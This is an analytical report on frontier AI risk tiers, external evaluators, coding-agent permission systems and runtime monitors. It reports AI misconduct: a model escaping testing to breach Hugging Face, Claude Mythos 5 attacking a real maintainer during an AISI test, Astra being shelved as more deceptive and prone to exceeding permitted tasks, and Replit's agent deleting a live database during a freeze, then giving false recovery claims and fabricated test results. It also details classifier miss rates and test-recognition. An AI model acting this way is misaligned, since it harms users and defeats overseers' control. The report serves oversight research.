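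Further testing can settle an uncertain classification, as it did for OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that by 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

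A model can also do more once people give it new tools or find better ways to use it. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, by running about 10,000 coordinated AI agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would take roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents produced. Testing a single copy of a model for an afternoon can't measure what a group of this size could do. The result doesn't show how much of the success came from the model and how much from the coordination, but a company setting a tier would need to consider both.

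The third problem is that models may recognise tests and behave better in them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If a test can't identify a model trained to misbehave, a good result on it provides little reassurance about any other model.

Finally, people start using models in settings the testers didn't have in mind. In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work. By August it led 26%. Work counts as led by Claude when AI agents do most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. A February assessment of how much damage Claude could do by sabotaging research would have been out of date by August, even if the model had not changed.

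### Models that companies restricted or held back

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter tier, AI Safety Level 3. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out. It therefore treated the model as if it were dangerous, as OpenAI later did with Astra. The protections included filters on dangerous requests, rewards for finding ways around the filters, and tighter security.

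Anthropic had also made the stricter tier easier to meet eight days before the release, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect. The tier's security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This argument is plausible, but the change shows that a company can choose the stricter tier while reducing what it requires, so the label alone is not a good guide to how well protected a model is.

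The next case concerned hacking, which is not among Anthropic's four thresholds. In April 2026 the company restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Restricting the model was therefore reasonable on the evidence, although no tier in the current policy would have required it.

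In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but with Fable 5, software selects which model answers each request. More people can benefit from the stronger model this way, but any request can now go to the wrong model. A security engineer with a legitimate question might get the weaker model, while an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces might get the stronger one.

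OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, for a different reason. The model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. High and Critical are levels of ability, so neither would have revealed this problem. Two models can be equally good at hacking but differ greatly in how likely they are to hack without permission.

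### When the test is the dangerous part

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was assessing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. During the assessment, the model took harmful actions against a real software project and the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and described what happened in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

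Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the model thought everything was part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising this kind of test, and the replays can't fully separate the two.

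The incident happened because assumptions about the test setting were wrong. Testers turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and give it realistic tools so that the results apply to real use. These choices also make testing one of the riskiest uses of the model. The set-up would have been safe only if the model had stayed within the exercise, which testers can't assume of a new model.

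OpenAI had made a similar mistake with its own tests. Also in July, an unreleased model it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the internal use of its leading models and its largest training runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do.

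Watching the most dangerous work most closely is a sensible rule, but OpenAI put this work in the wrong class. The framework's tiers would not have corrected the error. The first model to reach Critical was Astra, which was not involved, so the model that escaped was in a lower tier. At that tier, the framework mainly required safeguards before release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools on models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this to every use with tools. Staff should pause the work if they can't establish within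 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company could save most of that by monitoring only the models it considers dangerous, but the monitoring would depend on the same judgement that had just failed. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitoring based on tool access is cruder than monitoring based on risk, but the company can apply it without predicting what the model will do.

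### Decisions that laboratories hand to AI

The people who set these tiers increasingly rely on AI to do so. AI agents create the data and settings that companies use to test new models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, call the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents *handoff*. They divide the handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

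The first part is nearly complete at the leading companies. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. At OpenAI, AI agents do 5.7 days of work for every day a person works.

AI now also does most of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. The software flags one or two records in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read at most one in a million. Most of the records are probably routine, so that proportion is not alarming in itself, but it means people will rarely notice a problem that the software misses. Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the later stages, in which software summarises the flagged records and people read them.

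Senior staff at AI companies still set the general direction of research and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, but they are handing more decisions to AI. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it has not said which ones. Companies expect to be able to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

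Pistillo and colleagues write that "formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision," because people tend to approve what those who prepared the options recommend. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway, but it is high enough to cast doubt on any untested approval process.

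An AI agent might design the tests for a new model, another might run them, and a third might summarize the results for the executive who approves the release. If the summary leaves out a worrying result, the executive could put the model in the wrong tier despite following every step of the policy, and the decision would still count as a human one under company rules.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that companies should check whether the person who approves a release understands it. A well-argued safety document used to be good evidence that someone understood the release, but people under time pressure can now have AI write one. In their proposal, decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge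 it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a more direct measurement: a company slips deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and counts how many of them people reject. They also want companies to publish a list of decisions that AI may not make and to report every case where AI made one anyway. Most available figures come from companies that chose what to disclose and how to measure it, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

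### Should tiers be fixed or reviewed repeatedly?

The main argument for fixed tiers is that a company makes a promise before it knows what it will have to give up to keep it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. An outsider could at least have asked whether the models had reached that level and whether the company had paused.

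Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and says it might also pause in other cases. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the framework's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

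This argument about competition is serious because a company that falls behind loses influence over how others behave. But it also weakens fixed tiers when they would matter most. A company is most tempted to relax a threshold when a rival is about to release something, and under these policies it could do so without breaking its own rules.

Early tests of a model can mislead because a company can't know in advance what tools people will give it or how they will use it, so the company has to classify the model repeatedly. These reviews take time, and each one gives the company another opportunity to loosen its requirements. Anthropic's first policy required a full reassessment after every three months of improvements to a model. The company changed this to six months in 2024 because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

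Tests and safeguards change too quickly to settle years ahead, but a company can set in advance who decides, which events require a new review, and what happens while the answer is uncertain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Because this ties reviews to training runs, a fast-improving model would get more of them than a slow-improving one.

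The decisions on Opus 4 and Astra are a useful precedent for uncertain cases. Both companies presumed that the model belonged in the higher tier unless tests could rule it out. This is safer than waiting for proof, and further testing supported the presumption in Astra's case. But companies may soon be unable to rule out the top tier for any new model. The tiers would then no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and companies would have to sort by something else, such as who is using the model or what it can access.

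### What outside assessors can see

Until recently, outside testers usually examined the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this because it hopes to do the testing, but its point about timing is correct.

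On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the projects.

| Group | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
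| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors can see information that a pre-release tester can't, including how a model behaved during training and what the company's monitors flagged. METR can choose its own priorities within the run. If OpenAI had put a model in the wrong tier because the company's tests missed something, METR or Transluce would have a reasonable chance of finding out.

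Apollo is less free to tell the public what it finds. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of employee-level access. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept that promise, but welcomes the programme because the company started it voluntarily. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which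 might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

Anthropic has gone further on access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees' and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues note that when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the public version of its report left out most of the decisive evidence. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped partway through the project. METR's assessment bears directly on whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research, so for now outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement and Anthropic's own.

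## Can users of AI agents sort actions in advance into those that need approval?

A laboratory's tier covers a whole model, so people who use an AI agent still have to decide which of its actions need approval. They can make some of these decisions in advance, mainly by limiting what the agent can access. Sorting actions by type works less well, because the same command can be harmless in one place and do serious damage in another. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer.

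### How two coding agents divide actions

According to Anthropic's documentation, users of Claude Code, a coding agent, can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or make the agent ask first. They also choose a *permission mode*, which applies to actions the rules don't cover. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most file edits, commands and network use. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second AI model called a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Another mode skips nearly all checks, though rules that forbid an action still apply. Approving the agent's plan can also switch the mode, so users may lose track of which mode is active.

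Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, separates limits on what the agent can do from rules for when it has to ask for approval. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a *sandbox*, a restricted area whose limits the operating system enforces. By default, the agent can work freely in the project folder but has no network access, and it has to ask before going beyond these limits. Users can send these requests to an automatic reviewer, or turn off both the sandbox and the requests.

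| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Read-only actions and most edits in the project folder | Reading files, plus edits and commands in the project folder |
| Needs a check | Most other actions (the classifier decides), and anything the user's "ask" rules cover (the user decides) | Edits outside the folder and network access (the user decides, or an automatic reviewer if switched on) |
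| Blocked | Anything the user's "deny" rules cover, and actions the classifier rejects | With the automatic reviewer on, requests it rates as a critical risk |

For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows the network destinations it expects, blocks those it doesn't want, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Approval is therefore the default for sites that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

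### How often the automatic reviewers are wrong

The Claude Code classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reviews them.

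Anthropic first tested the classifier on real actions from its employees' sessions, including 52 that went beyond what the employee had authorised, and on artificial attempts to send data out. It later tested the classifier on dangerous commands that the company had also shown to human testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on real internal requests and on artificial cases in which the agent went too far (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

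*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. The researchers used an AI model, with some human checking, to judge whether each of 253 actions was acceptable.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
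| Anthropic, artificial data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The miss rates differ so much mostly because they were measured on different cases. The 81% includes file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier, and it was measured on an earlier version of the product. People often give agents vague instructions, though, and the companies' own figures may be too optimistic for those cases. The 17% is also imprecise. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

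In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

Anthropic also had to choose a threshold for blocking actions. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the unauthorised actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the acceptable ones. If one action in 1,000 is unauthorised, then out of 10,000 actions the quick check would wrongly block about 850 and miss, on average, fewer than one of the ten unauthorised ones. Adding the slower check cuts the false blocks to about 40 but raises the misses to nearly two. That trade-off is reasonable for routine coding, but not for an agent that could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

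### The same command in different places

One Claude Code mode lets the agent delete files in the project folder without asking. This is fairly safe if another system keeps earlier versions of the files, but not if the folder holds the only copy. Uploading code is routine when it goes to a private store but could be a leak when the store is public. A command's name can also reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged users' files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks ordinary but runs whatever is in the script.

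Under Claude Code's default rules, whether an action is blocked depends on the circumstances as well as the command. The classifier should block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but let it delete the exact jobs it created. If a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The rules even block some deletions in shared scratch folders, presumably because other programs may be using the files.

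*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should check authority each time an agent uses a tool, rather than grant it broadly at the start. Somebody still has to write the policy in advance, but it can refer to facts known only when the agent acts, such as whether a database is live.

### What a permission rule could have stopped at Replit

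In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he recovered it.

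The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still run the command. A rule enforced outside the model could have stopped the deletion, most simply by denying the agent write access to the live database. As its main fix, Replit similarly began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware.

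Requiring approval for every deletion would have been less reliable. Agents that build software may delete test data many times a day, and Lemkin could have mistaken the harmful request for another of these and approved it if it didn't show which database was involved. Telling the agent not to touch the database is even less reliable. In Claude Code, the classifier takes account of such instructions, but they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

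No permission rule could have stopped the agent from giving Lemkin false information about recovery, because making a statement requires no permission. Yan and colleagues add that the agent had earlier fabricated data and test results. Lemkin could catch such errors only by checking for himself, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

### Recent errors as a warning

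The fabricated results came before the deletion, so they might have served as a warning. Yan and colleagues tested more generally whether an agent's recent errors help predict later ones. They studied 163 sessions from five software projects, counting false claims about the project and invalid actions as errors. In one session, the agent looked for a script in the wrong place. Three minutes later, it reported that a set-up step was missing, although the step was in a file it had already inspected.

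The study fitted two statistical models to the earlier sessions. Both used background information such as the project and the time elapsed, and one also used the agent's error history. In that model, each error could raise the predicted rate of further errors for a few minutes, with the effect gradually fading. The study then compared the models on 78 later sessions containing 52 errors. A second test used 950 runs of a benchmark, with 9,017 decisions and 270 failures, and always scored the models on runs left out of the fitting.

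| Held-out prediction | Gain from using error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| When errors happen in coding sessions | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| When they happen and of which kind | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Whether a benchmark decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A gain of one *nat*, a logarithmic unit, means that a model assigned about 2.7 times as much probability to the observed events. Spread over the 52 errors, the first gain is a factor of about 1.2 per error. Error history was therefore useful for predicting errors, but far from reliable.

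Yan and colleagues call the results exploratory. They had explored the data before choosing this larger test set, and the intervals don't account for that or for labelling mistakes. On an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the gain was smaller and its 95% interval included zero. Difficult tasks could also produce clusters of errors without one error causing the next. The researchers labelled the errors afterwards, whereas a supervisor would first have to notice them.

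They also trained a policy that switches between human and AI control. It did better than leaving either in charge throughout, but they showed this only in simulation. The simulation assumed that human checking makes follow-on errors less likely, and the best division of work depended heavily on how strongly one error led to another. With this effect at its standard strength, people were in charge 46% of the time in runs that began under AI control. That share fell to less than 1% at half the strength and rose to 74% at one and a half times the strength.

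If the prediction results hold up, the right level of oversight can change during a task. A user might sensibly let an agent work alone for an hour, then go back to approving its actions after it makes two false claims about the project. Claude Code has a crude version of this switch, which goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But false claims, which made up 111 of the 161 errors in Yan and colleagues' coding sessions, don't trigger it.

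### How users delegate in practice

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also step in more often. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns. Users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work, which is a reasonable way to supervise if they can see what is going wrong.

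Users may often be unable to sort actions this way in advance. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't want. They sorted these failures into 23 types, such as exceeding the agent's authority, misreporting what the agent had done and continuing without making progress. They showed examples to 73 experienced users, who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice.

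Reddit posts can't show how common these failures are, since people tend to post about unusual or frustrating events. The ratings are opinions rather than tests of what users noticed. But the finding is still a problem for anyone who plans to grant broad permissions and intervene when something looks wrong.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check their agents' actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss the harm this causes, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than others, so awareness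 alone doesn't seem to help. The autonomy developers gave their agents also varied more between developers than between kinds of work, which suggests that many people set permissions by habit rather than by the risk of the task.

### Frequent prompts or broad permissions?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This could mean that most requests are safe, so the company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern known as *approval fatigue*. Real users may do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but approval prompts were a poor safeguard in this experiment.

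Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

Many users tire of approval prompts and grant broad permissions once. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything. One user had pre-approved starting a second copy of Codex with no restrictions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such "always allow" choices quietly widen what users trust an agent to do.

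*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 reports the user had turned off approvals, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

Rules written in advance did badly in an experiment reported in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

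The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32), and 15 points less than the automatic reviewer (3 to 26). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, the person had approved 133 when asked. Setting rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but it did not reliably save time once Ting Yan included setup time.

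The three arrangements differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why the rules did worst. But choosing "ask" was reasonable, because the categories were types of action, and nobody can say in advance whether an agent should delete something without knowing what it is.

Approval prompts probably work better when they are few and clear. The group that had to approve every action read only 18 requests, written in plain language, and blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These figures come from different tasks, and users may reject a plan just because they want a different design, but the figures suggest that people pay attention when a request gives them a real choice.

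Users should therefore sort actions first by what the agent can reach and whether they could undo the damage, and keep only a few decisions for themselves. Someone in Lemkin's position could let the agent work freely on a copy of the database, withhold the password to the live one, and approve each transfer between them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a person who gets one such request a day has time to read it.

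## How is a wrong classification detected?

A user who watches a coding agent may notice a mistake within seconds, but most operators handle too many cases to watch each one. They can discover a wrong classification through checks before each decision, statistics over the following weeks, or audits and accidents months or years later. Early alarms can prevent harm, but they are often false because they respond to signs of trouble rather than actual mistakes. Later evidence is more reliable, but by the time it arrives, the system may have repeated the error thousands of times.

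| When | What the operator checks | What this can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a decision | Operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs, unusual signals inside the model | Wrong placement of single cases | Badly drawn limits, failures on ordinary-looking cases, mode confusion |
| Within weeks | Changes in inputs, scores or referral rates | A boundary that drift has put in the wrong place | Errors present from the start, errors too rare to change the totals, mode confusion |
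| Months or years later | Audits, outcomes, incident reports, recalls | All three kinds of error, if someone investigates the cause | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

### Checking the conditions

An *ODD monitor* compares current conditions with the limits of the operational design domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe how to set such limits for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace it back to conditions sensors can measure. For example, they class rain as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and they use similar bands for fog, light and speed.

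A monitor raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit, so it can detect a wrong classification, such as letting a car drive itself in rain it wasn't designed for. It can't detect that the limit itself is wrong. If the limit is 0.77 cm of rain an hour but the cameras start to fail at 0.5 cm, the monitor will raise no alarm at 0.6 cm. It also can't check a condition that no sensor measures, or detect that a driver is mistaken about whether the car is steering itself.

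Limits on single conditions are fairly easy to write, but limits that account for how conditions interact are not. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the operating domain from records of past operation. Each recorded state that counts as acceptable becomes an anchor point. A new state gets a closeness score between 0 and 1 for each anchor, and the method combines the scores as 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…. Two scores of 0.5, for example, combine to 0.75.

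The operator sets the alarm by deciding what share of acceptable states it is willing to exclude by mistake. If that share is 1%, the operator picks the threshold that about 1% of a separate set of acceptable states fail to reach. This fixes only the rate of false alarms. The number of dangerous states that get through depends on how different they look from the acceptable ones.

A person should still review any limits that software derives. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to refine theirs. Under one of the resulting rules, the car is outside its domain above about 44 km/h. Under another, for the same light, fog and sun angle, it is back inside above 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. That looks more like a quirk of the simulated data than a safe limit.

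### Why unfamiliar inputs and unsafe inputs differ

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* checks whether an input differs from the data used to train the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may include too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that its training images did cover. An OOD detector has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it is unlikely to flag the sign the model failed to learn, because that sign looks like the training data.

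*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether a monitor could pick out the photographs in which person-detection software had missed someone. On ordinary photographs, three standard out-of-distribution (OOD) methods had an AUC between 52.5% and 54.3%, where 50% is guessing. The researchers' own monitor, trained on examples of the software's failures, reached 92.9%.

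The comparison favours the new monitor, because the standard methods had learned only from images the software handled correctly. But it shows that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs can be almost useless for detecting failures on familiar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting failures.

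Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors may not measure unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that they test whether the model's internal features are unusual or its confidence in its answer is low, and that a new kind of input may cause neither.

A monitor trained on failures is limited to learning from failures that somebody has already collected. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested their monitor on six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, and its average AUC fell to 80.3%. An operator who relied on it there would have accepted images in which the software found only 34.2% of the people, compared with 29.1% without a monitor.

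### How well monitors work in tests

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measured four simple properties of each image, such as brightness, and flagged values that were extreme compared with the training images. The *out-of-model-scope* monitor looked for unusual signals inside the model.

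The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen. The model made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
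| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half the errors, largely because they rejected 41% of the images. The error rate among the images they accepted was only slightly lower than among all images. The ODD monitor caught 4.6 points of error by rejecting 20.5% of all images, while rejecting that many at random would have caught about 4.1. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

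The ODD monitor still has a purpose, since an aircraft outside the approved approach shouldn't be using the system even if the system finds the runway. The OOD monitor also did much better when the researchers deliberately degraded the images. With heavy noise, the model failed on 81.6% of them, and the monitor caught every failure. In the thickest simulated fog, which was unfamiliar to the model, the model was still right on 70.7% of the images, but the monitor rejected 94% of the images it got right.

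Results from driving are mixed. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor to flag when a car's laser-based detector may have missed a road user ahead. The detector had missed at least one in 15.25% of the 6,019 test frames. When the monitor was set to catch half of these frames, it also flagged 24% of the frames with no missed road user. To catch 90%, it had to flag 64% of the frames with no miss, which means about 137 correct alarms and 544 false ones per 1,000 frames. At the test's rate of two frames a second, the car would average more than one alarm a second, far too many to brake for each one. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight extra signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

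Treating low confidence as a warning of a missed object did worse than guessing in tests. Frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the detector is usually very confident about at least one of them.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports far better figures. Its driving monitor caught 29 of 31 failures in difficult scenarios and raised no false alarms in 100 normal ones. But with only 100 normal scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The monitor also checks written rules, so it depends on someone having written the right ones. The paper attributes at least one of the two misses to a gap in those rules.

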